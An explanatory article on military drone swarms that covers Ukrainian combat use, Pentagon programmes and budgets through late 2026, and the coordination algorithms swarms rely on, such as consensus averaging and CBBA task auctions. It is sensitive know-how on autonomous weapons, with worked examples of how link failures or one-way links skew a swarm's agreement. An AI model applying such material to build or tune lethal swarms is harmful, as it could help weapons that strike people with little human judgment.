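# Military drone swarms and collaborative autonomy: control, deception and the safety of shared software

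## What a drone swarm is and what collaborative autonomy adds

A drone swarm is a group of uncrewed vehicles that exchange information and adjust to one another during a mission. The vehicles may be aircraft, boats, submersibles or ground robots. Armed forces hope that swarms will overwhelm defences that can stop a few attackers, and will let a small crew run many vehicles at once. Ukrainian units have flown small swarms in combat since about 2024. The United States has experimented with swarms for a decade, and in 2026 the Trump administration asked Congress for $54.6 billion for a single Pentagon office that works on autonomous warfare.

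In everyday use, "swarm" covers almost any large number of drones in the air together. The narrower definition requires the drones to exchange information and adjust to one another during the mission. If one drone in a swarm fails halfway to the target, at least one of the others changes its course, timing or job in response. In a salvo, which is a number of weapons fired together, the rest fly on unchanged, however many there are. In a fleet of individually piloted drones, the others may also adapt, but their pilots coordinate the changes by talking to each other on the ground. The definition doesn't depend on size, so as few as three aircraft can form a swarm.

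Collaborative autonomy is software that lets several vehicles share information, divide tasks and replan together with little operator input. Swarming alone requires less. Boats that broadcast their positions and keep an even spacing form a simple swarm, even if every boat has the same job and an operator has planned the whole route. With collaborative autonomy, the same boats could divide a stretch of sea among themselves, send the nearest one to look at a radar contact, and split its area among the others while it is away. The operator would order the search and hear about the contact, but would not have to reassign any boat.

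"All-domain" means covering air, sea surface, underwater and land vehicles, though officials sometimes use it more broadly. In his testimony, *On the American Small Drone Industrial Base* (Marks, 2026), Major General Steven Marks, who directs the Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, told senators that autonomy runs from the seafloor to space and into cyberspace. In either sense, the term describes the range of vehicles that a programme or piece of software covers and doesn't imply that they cooperate. A navy can buy all-domain software and still run each boat and aircraft on a separate plan.

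### A light show, a mass attack and three drones over a trench

Designers of a drone display over a stadium compute every drone's path beforehand, and during the show each drone follows its own path against a shared clock. If one drops out, it leaves a dark spot in the picture and the others carry on. The display is not a swarm, although it looks like one, because the drones do not respond to one another. *Drone Swarms Go to War*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, contrasts such preprogrammed shows with combat software that lets swarming drones adapt to one another's motion.

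Mass attacks with one-way drones, which fly into their targets and explode, are harder to classify. Russia has sent hundreds of them at Ukraine in a single night. Planners coordinate such a raid in advance, and can stagger launches and bend routes so that the drones arrive together from several directions. If each drone then flies its stored route and exchanges no information with the rest, the raid is a salvo, however large. It would become a swarm if drones that met an unexpected radar sent a warning to the others, and the others changed course in response. The two can look the same from the ground, so a video of many drones converging on a target is poor evidence of swarming. Good evidence has to come from the software, the radio traffic or the people who ran the mission.

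The same caution applies to procurement figures. ExecutiveGov (2026), a trade publication, reported that the Pentagon had delivered more than 1,300 one-way attack drones and over 100 uncrewed surface and underwater vessels to US Central Command that year, as part of a $782 million effort that also included about 24,000 counter-drone systems. These figures show how many vehicles were delivered, but not whether any two of them can work together.

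The Ukrainian groups do meet the definition. They run on software from Swarmer, a Ukrainian company with American investors. The fullest public account of them is To Vima's *AI-Powered Drone Swarms Have Now Entered the Battlefield*, the licensed text of a 2025 Wall Street Journal report. Ukrainian forces first used the software to lay mines and later to attack Russian soldiers, equipment and infrastructure. In a common operation, one reconnaissance drone and two drones carrying small bombs target a trench. The operator gives them a zone to search and the command to engage when an enemy position comes into view. The reconnaissance drone maps a route for the bombers, and the software then determines which bomber drops its load and when. The software also adjusts if, for example, a drone runs out of battery.

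An officer whose unit had used Swarmer's software more than a hundred times said that he typically flies three drones with it, and that other units had flown up to eight. Serhii Kupriienko, the company's chief executive, said that it had tested the software with 25 drones and was preparing a test with more than 100. A typical mission takes three people, a planner, a drone operator and a navigator, where the officer would otherwise have needed nine. That is still one person per drone. The officer also said that the drones had at first exchanged so much information that they overloaded their network. The software also raises the price of each drone, which matters to an army that loses many of them.

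It is less clear what the human decides than how many people are involved. Swarmer told the Journal that a human ultimately decides whether to pull the trigger. According to the officer, the operator picks the zone and commands the engagement, and the software picks the drone and the moment. This leaves open whether the operator looks at the particular trench before the bombs fall or approves in advance whatever the reconnaissance drone finds within the zone. *Drone Swarms Go to War*, a retelling that credits the Journal, reports that the operator orders strikes on targets marked in the reconnaissance drone's video and can abort the mission. That would settle the question, but the Journal's text has no such detail. It also lacks the retelling's claims that Swarmer designed the software for up to 690 drones and that the operator can transmit to the group only once a minute. The retelling also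 credits the officer with the remark that one sets the target and the drones do the rest, which was made by Kupriienko, who sells the product. The extra details may well be true and come from another source, but they deserve less weight than the officer's account.

Not everyone would call three drones a swarm. Bob Tollast, a researcher at the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, told the Journal that the Ukrainian operations fall short of what many would consider a full swarm, which could mean hundreds of drones moving together and reacting on their own. He added that even a little autonomous teaming would be impressive. The disagreement is about scale, which is separate from the definition. Three aircraft can coordinate in the same sense as three hundred, but success with three is weak evidence that the method will work amid the radio traffic, losses and confusion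 of three hundred.

### The layers of software

An autonomy stack is the software that turns a mission order into a vehicle's movements, and engineers divide it into layers. Vehicle autonomy steers a single vehicle, keeps it stable and avoids collisions. Mission autonomy sits above it and decides what the vehicle or the group should do next, such as which bomber drops first over the trench. An orchestrator turns an operator's stated intent, such as "watch this strait until morning", into tasks for individual vehicles in a mixed fleet. The Pentagon's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator is an attempt to buy one. Collaborative autonomy belongs mostly to the mission layer but depends on the vehicle layer, since a plan that gives a job to the nearest boat fails if that boat cannot hold its course. In principle, a buyer can keep the vehicle layer that came with a boat and put another company's mission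 layer on top. Most hopes for common architectures depend on that possibility.

### How much swarming combat has seen

Very little combat use of drone swarms has been documented. The best-documented cases are Ukrainian and usually involved three drones, with a maximum of eight. The evidence for them comes largely from one officer and the company that makes the software. Analysts told the Journal that they knew of no earlier regular use in combat. Zak Kallenborn, a drone-warfare specialist at King's College London, said that swarms had until then been "more prophecy than reality".

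The earliest claim of using a drone swarm in combat comes from Israel, whose military officials told local media in 2021 that they had used a swarm of small drones to locate, identify and attack militants in Gaza. According to To Vima, the Israeli military appears not to have spoken of swarming since, and some specialists suspect difficulties with the technology. The military declined to comment. This single announced use remains only a claim, because no details of how the drones coordinated have been published.

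Russia has fielded drones in enormous numbers, but the evidence that they swarm is thin. Citing open-source reporting, Marks warned the Senate about Russia's Rubicon unit, which buys its equipment centrally, trains its own operators, develops its own tactics, and hunts artillery and supply hubs behind the front. These are organisational practices that do not involve drones adjusting to one another in flight. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* examined Russian and Ukrainian efforts and concluded that drones with machine-learning functions still generally need an operator, for instance to identify a target or to adapt the model to a new environment. On that reading, most of the aircraft that both armies call AI drones are individually supervised and have some automatic functions.

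China and Turkey have demonstrated or advertised more swarm capability than they have used. To Vima lists China among the countries pursuing the technology, along with the United States, France, Russia and South Korea. In 2017 the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group flew 119 small fixed-wing aircraft together in a demonstration, but China has fought no war since in which it could try the method. The Turkish manufacturer STM has advertised swarm operation for its Kargu, a small quadcopter with a warhead. A United Nations panel of experts reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used the Kargu-2, but the controversy that followed was about whether the weapon chose its own targets. The panel did not establish that several Kargu-2s had worked as a group, so Turkish swarming is still only a manufacturer's claim.

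### American programmes from Perdix to the Autonomous Warfare Command

The United States has the longest public record of experiments. In 2016 three jet fighters released more than 100 Perdix drones, each small enough to hold in the hand. The Defense Department said the drones had shown collective decision-making, adaptive formation flying and "self-healing", meaning that the formation closed up when a drone dropped out. From 2017 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research arm, ran OFFSET (Offensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), which aimed to give small infantry units as many as 250 air and ground robots for fighting in cities. Both were research efforts, and neither gave the forces a swarm they could order in quantity.

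The Replicator initiative of 2023 aimed to field large numbers of cheap, expendable drones to counter China. *The Pentagon's $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare*, a commentary in Defense One, gives a harsh account of what followed. The chosen drones had persistent technical faults, fitted badly with existing command systems, and cost too much to build in the numbers required. Many of the systems on offer were unfinished or only concepts. The initiative had no budget line of its own, so officials had to keep moving money from elsewhere, which annoyed Congress. Most important for collaborative autonomy, the Pentagon began with the vehicles and left coordination for later, and Replicator failed to procure software that could command large groups of different drones.

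In late 2025 the Pentagon dissolved Replicator into the new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG). According to Marks, the group seats operators beside engineers so that developers learn at once of problems found in use, and it tests equipment hard enough to find its operational limits. The emphasis has moved towards software. Jules Hurst, the acting Pentagon comptroller, described DAWG as a "pathfinder" that tests orchestration tools with private firms. The Pentagon also chose Shield AI to put its Hivemind pilot software into LUCAS, a low-cost attack drone. The Defense One commentary welcomes the change but doubts that everything around it is ready, since the armed forces still lack an established doctrine for swarm warfare.

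Early in 2026 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office invited companies into Swarm Forge, a series of field trials for small drone swarms. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon preparing for drone swarm 'crucible'* sets out the terms. Officials acknowledged in the solicitation that the country "currently lacks the inventory and the doctrine" for massed, coordinated, low-cost robots. The solicitation followed a demonstration at Camp Blanding in Florida on 8 January 2026, in which a drone blew up an inflatable tank. Officials called the demonstration the first kinetic drone swarm on American soil.

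Swarm Forge has the most useful definition of a mixed swarm so far. Officials use "heterogeneous" to mean control and autonomy software from several vendors, "not simply the use of different platforms offered by a singular vendor". A company that flies two of its own models together has therefore not demonstrated a mixed swarm. The difficulty is in getting one firm's software to work with another's. The size requirement is much easier to meet, since a swarm needs at least four aircraft operating at the same time, one more than the usual Ukrainian group and half as many as the largest.

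The plan was to hold trials every quarter, called Crucibles, starting on 22–26 June 2026, and to have complete packages of aircraft, software and tactics ready to pass to operational units within 90 days. Companies have to complete whole missions autonomously, such as surveillance, or finding, fixing and attacking a target. The Pentagon wants decentralised control, so that losing one vehicle does not disable the rest, and navigation and communication that continue under jamming. It also wants what it calls in-field learning, which lets the system adjust its confidence thresholds and target categories during a mission. This is hard to reconcile with testing, because a recogniser whose thresholds change in the field is no longer quite the one that evaluators approved. Officials asked for "minimal operator intervention" under "meaningful human command", whereas Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's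 policy on autonomous weapons, refers to "appropriate levels of human judgment". The Swarm Forge trials concentrate on small aircraft, despite the talk of covering every domain.

On 29 June 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum that put nearly all of this under one official. The memorandum, the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026), became public on 1 July ("Department of War" is the administration's name for the Defense Department). The new manager directs programmes for smaller aircraft, surface and underwater vessels, ground vehicles and counter-drone systems. The memorandum lists autonomy and swarming software separately, so the Pentagon now treats it as something to buy in its own right. The manager does not direct major acquisition programmes or the Navy's medium uncrewed surface vessel, but is to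 coordinate with them on data and interfaces. DAWG and the counter-drone task force now report to the manager's office.

The memorandum gives a single office the power to approve programmes at their milestones, set technical standards, write the safety certification rules, oversee operational testing and determine when a system is ready for mass production. The office can also halt the fielding of any system, as far as the law allows. Hegseth defended the arrangement as a way to move faster, arguing that the United States had been slow to field such systems while its adversaries built millions a year. The drawback is that the office responsible for delivering quickly also writes the rules that could slow it down.

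The Pentagon next plans to create a command for the forces themselves. In June senators proposed a combatant command for robotic warfare under a four-star officer (Novelly, 2026, *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*), and the Senate Armed Services Committee voted 18 to 9 to send the floor a bill that would permit one (MeriTalk, *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*). On 30 September Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command. According to a timetable obtained by Vincent (2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*), the Pentagon intends to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and to reach initial operational capability by 1 October 2027.

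### The money, and what Congress has done with it

DAWG's original allocation for fiscal year 2026 was $225.9 million. The request for fiscal year 2027 was $54.6 billion, about 242 times as much. Only about $1 billion of that is in the ordinary defence budget. The other $53.6 billion depends on a separate $350 billion package that the administration wants to pass by reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate approve certain spending by simple majority.

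Hurst defended the choice in Breaking Defense's *Here's what's at risk if the Pentagon's $350B reconciliation gambit fails* (2026). He said reconciliation money gives the Pentagon more freedom over when to commit it and suits one-time increases and technology that changes quickly, and he named DAWG as an example. This is reasonable because an office that had a few hundred million dollars one year cannot sensibly sign contracts for fifty billion the next, and according to the Defense One commentary, the money is available for up to five years. But relying on it ties nearly the whole programme to one vote. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon's Big Bet on Reconciliation Sparks Lawmaker Concerns* reports that Representative Ronny Jackson, a Texas Republican, raised that worry with Hegseth at a hearing on 29 April.

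Congress has so far been unwilling to provide the full funding requested. The House Appropriations Committee gave DAWG only the $1 billion and called the reliance on reconciliation "risky and uncoordinated", according to MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill*. In July, House Republicans offered a reconciliation framework with $60 billion for all of defence, about $290 billion less than requested. The House adopted the budget resolution behind the framework by two votes, but the Senate did not vote on a budget resolution before the November elections, as Mesa (2026) reported in *Trump pushes $350B military bill, says Democrats will "block and resist"*.

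Senate appropriators instead moved some of the money into the annual budget. Their bill has an additional $3 billion for DAWG, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. If that comes on top of the $1 billion, the group would receive about 7 per cent of what the administration wanted. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* argues that industry invests when it can count on steady orders, which one-time funding does not provide. The Pentagon has also been slow to commit the flexible money. Almost a year after Congress passed the previous reconciliation act, it had committed only half of the act's defence funds.

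By early December 2026 Congress had enacted none of the request. On 18 November the Senate majority leader, John Thune, called passage of the large package an "open question", according to CBS News' *Thune says it's still an "open question"*. After Congress returned from its Thanksgiving break, Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* described the package's prospects as reaching a dead end before Democrats take control of both chambers in January. None of the twelve annual spending bills was law as of 30 November, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline*, and the government was running on stopgap funding until 11 December. Stopgaps generally hold a programme near the previous year's rate, which for DAWG means hundreds of millions of dollars, not tens of billions.

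The new command has the same difficulty. Myers (2026) reported in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command* that its start-up money is to come from the reconciliation bill. A new combatant command also needs legal authority, and the defence authorisation bill that might provide it was still in negotiation after the Thanksgiving break. According to Vincent, the officials setting up the command wrote in a memo that, without legislation, the defense secretary can delegate the authorities he already has.

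## How vehicles in a swarm agree and divide tasks

When drone boats search a strait together, they use consensus algorithms to agree on information they all need, such as a suspicious ship's speed, and task allocation to divide the work, such as which boat searches which sector. Both methods depend on messages between the boats, and designs differ in how heavily they rely on the network.

### Who has to talk to whom

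Under central coordination, one computer collects every vehicle's position and sensor reports, plans for the whole group and sends the orders. It can compare every assignment with every other, but each vehicle needs a working connection to it. If a search boat sinks, the computer can give its sector to another boat. If the computer fails or jamming cuts it off, the boats can only finish their last orders or fall back on their lost-link behaviour, the response designers program in advance for a loss of contact.

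A central planner that finishes before launch avoids this weakness because it needs no network during the mission. The US Navy's Optimized Cross Domain Swarm Sensing software (OCDSS) plans missions for mixed groups of aircraft, surface craft and underwater vehicles. According to the U.S. Navy's *Navy Successfully Demonstrates Swarm Mission Planning Tech* (2025), it runs thousands of simulations to find the best combination of vehicles, sensors and arrangement for a mission. The Navy tried it on port security at the Coastal Trident exercise in August 2024 and demonstrated it in Maryland in June 2025. The Navy calls both a success but has given no figures for how well the chosen groups performed. Choosing a good group before launch is also a different task from reassigning work at sea when a boat drops out.

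In a hierarchy, vehicles report to a nearby leader, and the leaders coordinate with each other or with a commander above them. A follower needs only a link to its own leader, so less traffic has to cross the whole network. Losing a leader is more disruptive than losing a follower, because all the leader's followers are cut off until they have a new one. They can choose a successor by max-consensus, which Olfati-Saber and Murray analyse alongside averaging in *Consensus problems in networks of agents with switching topology and time-delays*. Each vehicle starts with its own rank number and keeps passing on the highest number it has so far. Once the highest number has reached every vehicle, the one that started with it takes over.

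Under decentralised coordination, every vehicle runs the same software, exchanges messages with whichever neighbours are in range and works out its own part. The network only has to link each vehicle to every other, directly or through relays. The organisers of Swarm Forge asked for decentralised control so that losing one vehicle would not disable the rest, but software alone can't ensure that. For example, if boats A, B and C lie in a line and A and C are out of range of each other, losing B splits the group, even though B has no special role in the software.

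Adding links removes such weak points but increases traffic. If every drone sends a separate message to every other, 3 drones produce 6 messages a round, 8 produce 56 and 100 produce 9,900. Even the small Ukrainian groups overloaded their network at first.

### Flocking, from animation to thirty drones

The simplest decentralised rules come from computer graphics. Reynolds (1987), in *Flocks, Herds, and Schools*, simulated flocks as an alternative to scripting the path of every bird. In order of priority, each simulated bird, or "boid", avoids collisions with neighbours and obstacles, matches its neighbours' speed and direction, and stays close to them (SIGGRAPH's summary, *Flocks, Herds, and Schools*). Matching speed helps prevent collisions, since boids that move alike tend to keep their distance.

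Each boid stays close to the centre of the nearby boids, not of the whole flock. No boid needs to know the flock's size or destination, and the flock can part around an obstacle and close up again. Drones that follow such rules need only short-range information, and the work for each one hardly grows with the size of the group. But flocking only keeps the drones together. It doesn't assign tasks, such as which of thirty drones should inspect a radar contact.

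Real aircraft also can't turn instantly, and they react to where their neighbours were when the last message left. At 8 metres per second, a position one second old is off by 8 metres. Vásárhelyi, Virágh and colleagues (2018) noted in *Optimized flocking of autonomous drones in confined environments* that researchers had rarely tried flocking models on hardware because the models left out such delays, along with limits on movement and communication. The group, based at Eötvös Loránd University (ELTE) in Budapest, included these delays and limits in its own model, then tuned it with an evolutionary algorithm, which tries many settings, keeps the best and varies them.

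The ELTE group had flown ten self-organised quadcopters outdoors by 2014, according to its *Chattering drone swarms, synchronized flight*. Four years later it flew 30 in a confined space at 8 metres per second, and the drones avoided obstacles and each other. Vásárhelyi and colleagues described this as the largest outdoor flock without central control reported until then. They also simulated a thousand drones. The flights are good evidence that local rules work on real aircraft despite delay, but they were research flights with no adversary and no tasks to divide.

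### Agreeing on a number

Matching a neighbour's speed is a simple case of consensus, which in this field means that all vehicles arrive at the same value of some quantity. Olfati-Saber, Fax and Murray (2007), in *Consensus and Cooperation in Networked Multi-Agent Systems*, brought the main results together. Each vehicle starts with its own value and repeatedly moves it part of the way towards its neighbours' values:

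xᵢ(k+1) = xᵢ(k) + ε Σⱼ (xⱼ(k) − xᵢ(k))

Here xᵢ(k) is the value that vehicle i holds after k rounds, the sum runs over its neighbours j, and ε is the step size, which sets how far it moves each time. (The general rule can also give some links more weight than others.)

Suppose that boats A, B and C estimate a distant ship's speed at 14, 16 and 30 knots. The average is 20, but no boat has all three figures. As before, A exchanges estimates with B, and B with C, and ε is ¼. In the first round, A receives only B's estimate, which is 2 knots higher, so A raises its own by half a knot. B's neighbours differ from it by −2 and +14 knots, which add up to 12, so B raises its estimate by 3 knots. C receives only B's estimate, which is 14 knots lower, so C lowers its own by 3.5 knots.

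| Round | A | B | C | Gap between A and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 14 | 16 | 30 | 16 |
| 1 | 14.5 | 19 | 26.5 | 12 |
| 2 | 15.63 | 19.75 | 24.63 | 9 |
| 3 | 16.66 | 19.94 | 23.41 | 6.75 |

The three values always add up to 60, because whatever one boat gains over a link, its neighbour loses. They can therefore settle only on the true average of 20.

The step size ε has to stay below one divided by the largest number of neighbours any vehicle has. B has the most here, with two, so the limit is ½. At exactly the limit, the group may never settle. For example, two boats with only each other as neighbours have a limit of 1, and with ε = 1 they would swap their numbers every round. Olfati-Saber and colleagues call choosing exactly the limit a common mistake.

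### Why the network sets the speed

In the table, the gap shrinks by a quarter in each round and takes 13 rounds to fall below half a knot. If A and C could also hear each other, it would shrink by three quarters each round, from 16 to 4 to 1 to 0.25, and would need only three rounds. The line is slower because C's information reaches A only after B has blended it with its own.

The network's algebraic connectivity measures how quickly averaging brings the vehicles into agreement. Engineers calculate it from a matrix called the graph Laplacian, which has one row and one column per vehicle. Each diagonal entry is a vehicle's number of neighbours, and every other entry is −1 if the two vehicles share a link and 0 if they don't. The matrix's smallest eigenvalue is always zero and corresponds to full agreement. Each of the others gives the rate at which averaging removes one pattern of disagreement.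 The second smallest, λ₂, is the algebraic connectivity, and it gives the rate for the pattern that takes longest to remove.

In each round, that disagreement shrinks to 1 − ελ₂ of its previous size. The factor is ¾ for three boats in a line, where λ₂ is 1, and ¼ for three boats that all communicate directly with each other, where λ₂ is 3. If the network splits in two, λ₂ is zero and the gap between the two parts never closes.

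The placement of communication links can matter more than their number. Olfati-Saber and colleagues simulated 100 vehicles with 300 links. The vehicles reached agreement about 22 times faster when some links ran at random across the group than when each vehicle communicated only with its nearest neighbours. The nearest-neighbour network needed 1,000 links to reach a similar speed. A few long-range radios or a relay aircraft could therefore help a swarm more than many extra short links, if they survive jamming.

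### Delay and broken links

If messages arrive late, vehicles correct errors that have already changed, and with a long enough delay these corrections increase the disagreement. In a continuous version of the algorithm with two-way links and the same delay τ on each, agreement requires τ < π/(2λₙ), where λₙ is the largest eigenvalue of the network's Laplacian matrix. A vehicle with many neighbours raises λₙ, which lowers the delay limit.

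Thirty vehicles can be linked as a star, with one hub connected to the other 29, or as a line. The formulas give the star a λ₂ about 90 times that of the line, so it agrees far faster, but it tolerates only about an eighth of the delay. A swarm that relays everything through one command ship is a star, so it tolerates little delay, and the ship is a single point of failure. Olfati-Saber and colleagues advise against networks with such hubs.

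Intermittent links are less of a problem. Jadbabaie, Lin and Morse proved in 2003 that a group using a similar averaging rule still reaches agreement if the links that appear during each period, taken together, connect everyone. An underwater vehicle that surfaces once an hour can therefore take part. But the value the group agrees on depends on the order in which links come and go, so nobody can calculate it beforehand. A ship's speed may also change faster than the group can agree on it.

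A permanent break does more harm. If the link between B and C fails after the second round, A and B settle on about 17.7 knots while C keeps 24.6. Both sides may treat their figure as final, and after an hour their predictions of the ship's position will be almost seven nautical miles apart. A link that works in only one direction is harder to notice. If A can transmit but not receive, its estimate stays at 14 and the other two drift towards it until all three boats agree on a figure 6 knots below the average. A later section explains how a vehicle that sends false data can exploit the same weakness.

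### Dividing the work by auction

Averaging can't determine which boat searches the northern sector, because a boat is either assigned to the task or not. Many decentralised systems use an auction instead. Each vehicle bids the score it would earn from a task, and the highest bidder takes it. The vehicles don't need an auctioneer if each one keeps its own list of the highest bids so far and compares it with its neighbours' lists, which is another use of max-consensus.

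The standard method is the consensus-based bundle algorithm (CBBA) of Choi, Brunet and How (2009), in *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation*. A bundle is the ordered list of tasks that a vehicle currently claims. The algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Each vehicle works out how much every open task would add to its score, given the tasks already in its bundle. It adds the most valuable one for which it can beat the highest bid on its list, and continues until the bundle is full or it can't win anything more.
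2. It sends its neighbours the list of highest bids, with the name of each winner and the age of the information.
3. It compares the lists it receives with its own. If another vehicle has outbid it, it drops the task and also every task it added afterwards, because it had calculated those later bids on the assumption that it would do the earlier task.
4. It rebuilds its bundle. The auction ends when no list changes any more.

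The same three boats, still in a line, now have three sectors to search. The scores below are higher for sectors closer to the boat. A boat can claim two sectors, but it earns 4 points less for the second because it arrives late.

| Boat | North | Centre | South |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 7 | 2 |
| B | 5 | 8 | 6 |
| C | 3 | 10 | 9 |

At first, each boat plans alone. A claims North with a bid of 10 and Centre with 3. B claims Centre with 8 and South with 2, while C claims Centre with 10 and South with 5. The boats then exchange lists. A receives B's higher bid for Centre and drops that sector. B receives C's higher bid for Centre and drops both Centre and South. B's bundle is now empty, so it can search South straight away and bids 6, which beats C's 5. C has received only B's earlier, lower bids, so it keeps both of its sectors.

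| Stage | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any messages | North 10, Centre 3 | Centre 8, South 2 | Centre 10, South 5 |
| After one exchange | North 10 | South 6 | Centre 10, South 5 |
| After two exchanges | North 10 | South 6 | Centre 10 |

In the second exchange C hears of B's 6 and gives up South. Every sector now has exactly one boat.

If the link between B and C fails after the first exchange, the boats' plans stay as shown in the middle row of the table. B goes to South, and C follows once it has finished Centre, so the group searches South twice. This wastes fuel and sends two boats into waters that each had planned to search alone. If the two Ukrainian bombers made the same error over a trench, they would carry out a second strike that nobody had planned.

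Suppose C has sunk. A and B still have C's bid of 10 for Centre on their lists, and neither can beat it, so nobody searches Centre. B cannot tell whether C has sunk or the link has broken, because C is silent in either case. Designers therefore need a time limit after which the others cancel a silent vehicle's bids. B would then add Centre to its bundle for 4 points. If C is still afloat, the two boats will search the same two sectors in opposite orders and may meet on the way. A shorter limit makes duplicated work more likely but reduces the time that sectors are left uncovered. The right choice depends on whether a missed sector or a repeated action would do more harm.

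### What "at least half the best" means

The result above scores 26 points. The best possible division, which sends B to Centre and C to South, scores 27. The auction did not produce it because C claimed its most valuable sector without accounting for what B could do instead. Choi and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, CBBA always earns at least half the best possible score.

An example with two boats, each able to take one task, comes close to the worst possible result. Boat A would earn 10 from the first task and 9.9 from the second, while boat B would earn 9.9 from the first and nothing from the second. A has the highest bid and takes the first task, which leaves B with nothing useful to do, so the group scores 10. If B had taken the first task and A the second, the group would have scored 19.8. The group's score can't fall below half the best possible score, because each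 winning bid rules out at most two assignments in the best plan, one for the same vehicle and one for the same task, and neither is worth more than the winning bid.

The proof assumes diminishing returns, meaning that a task never becomes more valuable because a vehicle has taken on other tasks. This assumption fails when two contacts lie side by side and far away, since a boat that visits one can inspect the other with almost no extra travel. The vehicles must also score tasks from the same accurate picture. If their pictures differ, they can still reach an assignment without conflicts, but its total value may fall below half of the best possible. Finally, the vehicles must finish the auction. On a fixed network with synchronised rounds, this takes at most as many exchanges as the number of tasks times the number of links between the two most distant vehicles. The limit is six in the search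 example, which needed two. It doesn't apply once the network splits.

*Distributed Observation Scheduling and Sensor Fusion For Large Agile Constellations* (2026) reports two of these difficulties with satellites. The scores came from a scheduling program and did not satisfy the diminishing-returns condition, so the researchers adjusted the bids to ensure the satellites could still agree. Reaching the stopping condition still took too much computing time for the planning period. When a group bids adjusted scores, the half-of-best guarantee does not automatically apply to the real ones.

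The guarantee also allows a group to complete only half the mission, since half the score is enough. If all sectors have equal value, for example, the group could leave every other one unsearched. CBBA typically does better than this worst case, but there are alternatives. In *Grouping Auction-Consensus Algorithm for Decentralized Task Allocation in Multi-Robot Systems* (2026), robots bid for clusters of neighbouring tasks instead of single ones. This method clearly outperformed CBBA when the aim was to keep total travel low. It stayed above roughly 90 per cent of the optimum in all tested configurations and settled within 14 rounds.

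The designer decides what counts as a good score, and the choice changes how the group behaves. *Bundle Length Tradeoffs in Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communications* (2026) compared three allocators, including an asynchronous version of CBBA, in which vehicles process messages as they arrive instead of waiting for a common round. *Asynchronous Decentralized Task Allocation for Dynamic Environments* (Johnson, Ponda and colleagues, 2011) had developed asynchronous versions further for real-time use. In the 2026 comparison, with perfect communications and ten targets, raising asynchronous CBBA's bundle limit from one task to twelve cut the robots' total effort by 19 per cent but delayed the end of the mission by 46 per cent, because long bundles let one robot take all the nearby tasks while others stand idle. The other two allocators behaved in the same way, so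 a commander should prefer short bundles to save time and long ones to save fuel.

There is much less field evidence than theory on how swarms divide tasks. The best public example is still the Ukrainian flights, which show that a small group of drones can divide the tasks in a strike under battlefield conditions. But Swarmer has not published how often two drones took the same task or neither took it.

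### Learned policies and language models

Auctions require designers to write the scores used to assign tasks. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, they instead reward a simulated team for its overall result, and training adjusts the vehicles' neural networks over many trial missions. Each vehicle then usually runs its own copy of the trained network, called a policy, using data from its sensors and neighbours. A policy can learn tactics that are hard to express as scores, such as using one drone as a decoy for a radar while another slips past. It can also act without waiting for rounds of bidding.

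In exchange, designers give up any proof that two copies of a trained network won't choose the same sector, that the group will earn at least half of the best score, or that it will stay stable up to a known delay. They can measure how often these failures occur in the situations they test, but a policy trained in teams of five may behave differently when one drone is lost or when a partner runs another company's software. In a mixed swarm as Swarm Forge defines it, drones normally run software from different companies.

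Language models mainly help before allocation, when someone has to turn an order into tasks. *UAVs Meet Embodied Intelligence* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews drones that combine these models with planning and flight control. An operator might ask a drone to fly closer to a building and photograph the damage, without listing waypoints or camera settings. The models also help to break long missions into steps and to revise those steps when circumstances change. But the same order may produce a different plan next time, and nothing in a language model ensures that every task has exactly one vehicle, or a vehicle that can do it. The survey therefore proposes surrounding the models with software that monitors execution and constrains physical actions.

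*Sensor-Driven Mission Synthesis for UAV/UGV Swarms* (Borghoff, Bottoni and Pareschi, 2026) goes further by using language models or other recognition software only to interpret sensor data and attach labels such as "possible spoofing". A Petri net, a formal diagram of permitted steps, coordinates the vehicles. Each label becomes a token with an expiry time, and a mission can start only when the required tokens are present within the same time window. These must include an authorisation from a supervisor, which may be a person or a policy. When communications are poor, vehicles follow local rules until new tokens arrive. As a form of runtime assurance, a separate circuit on each vehicle can block unsafe motor commands.

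This design restores some of the verifiability lost by using a language model, since engineers can check every sequence of steps that the net permits. They can't check the labels this way. If the recognition software mistakes a fishing boat for a hostile one, the net will still follow its permitted steps, but with the wrong label. Borghoff and colleagues illustrate the design with a coastal-surveillance case, which makes it easier to follow but can't show how often the labels would be wrong at sea.

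A similar compromise is possible with auctions. A language model could turn "watch this strait until morning" into a list of tasks and scores, and CBBA could divide the tasks among the boats. If the scores had diminishing returns, the proof would still guarantee at least half of the best possible total, but only as measured by the model's scores. The boats would not bid for a sector that the model had left off the list.

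### Emergent behaviour

Emergent behaviour is group behaviour that isn't written into any single vehicle's rules. A flock that parts around a tree is an example, since each boid has rules only about its neighbours and obstacles. Another is the double search of South, for which no boat's software contains an instruction. Drones that encircle a target because a planner stored that manoeuvre in each of them do not show emergent behaviour. Emergent behaviour doesn't have to be intelligent, useful or impossible to predict.

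Olfati-Saber and colleagues describe a case in which adding a link between vehicles made a formation unstable. They modelled vehicles that keep formation by measuring their positions relative to one another and react after a short delay. The controller looked sound on a single vehicle, where its corrections could have been about 2.5 times as strong before it became unstable. This safety margin was considerably smaller in formation, but the group remained stable until the researchers added a link that let vehicle 1 also know its position relative to vehicle 6.

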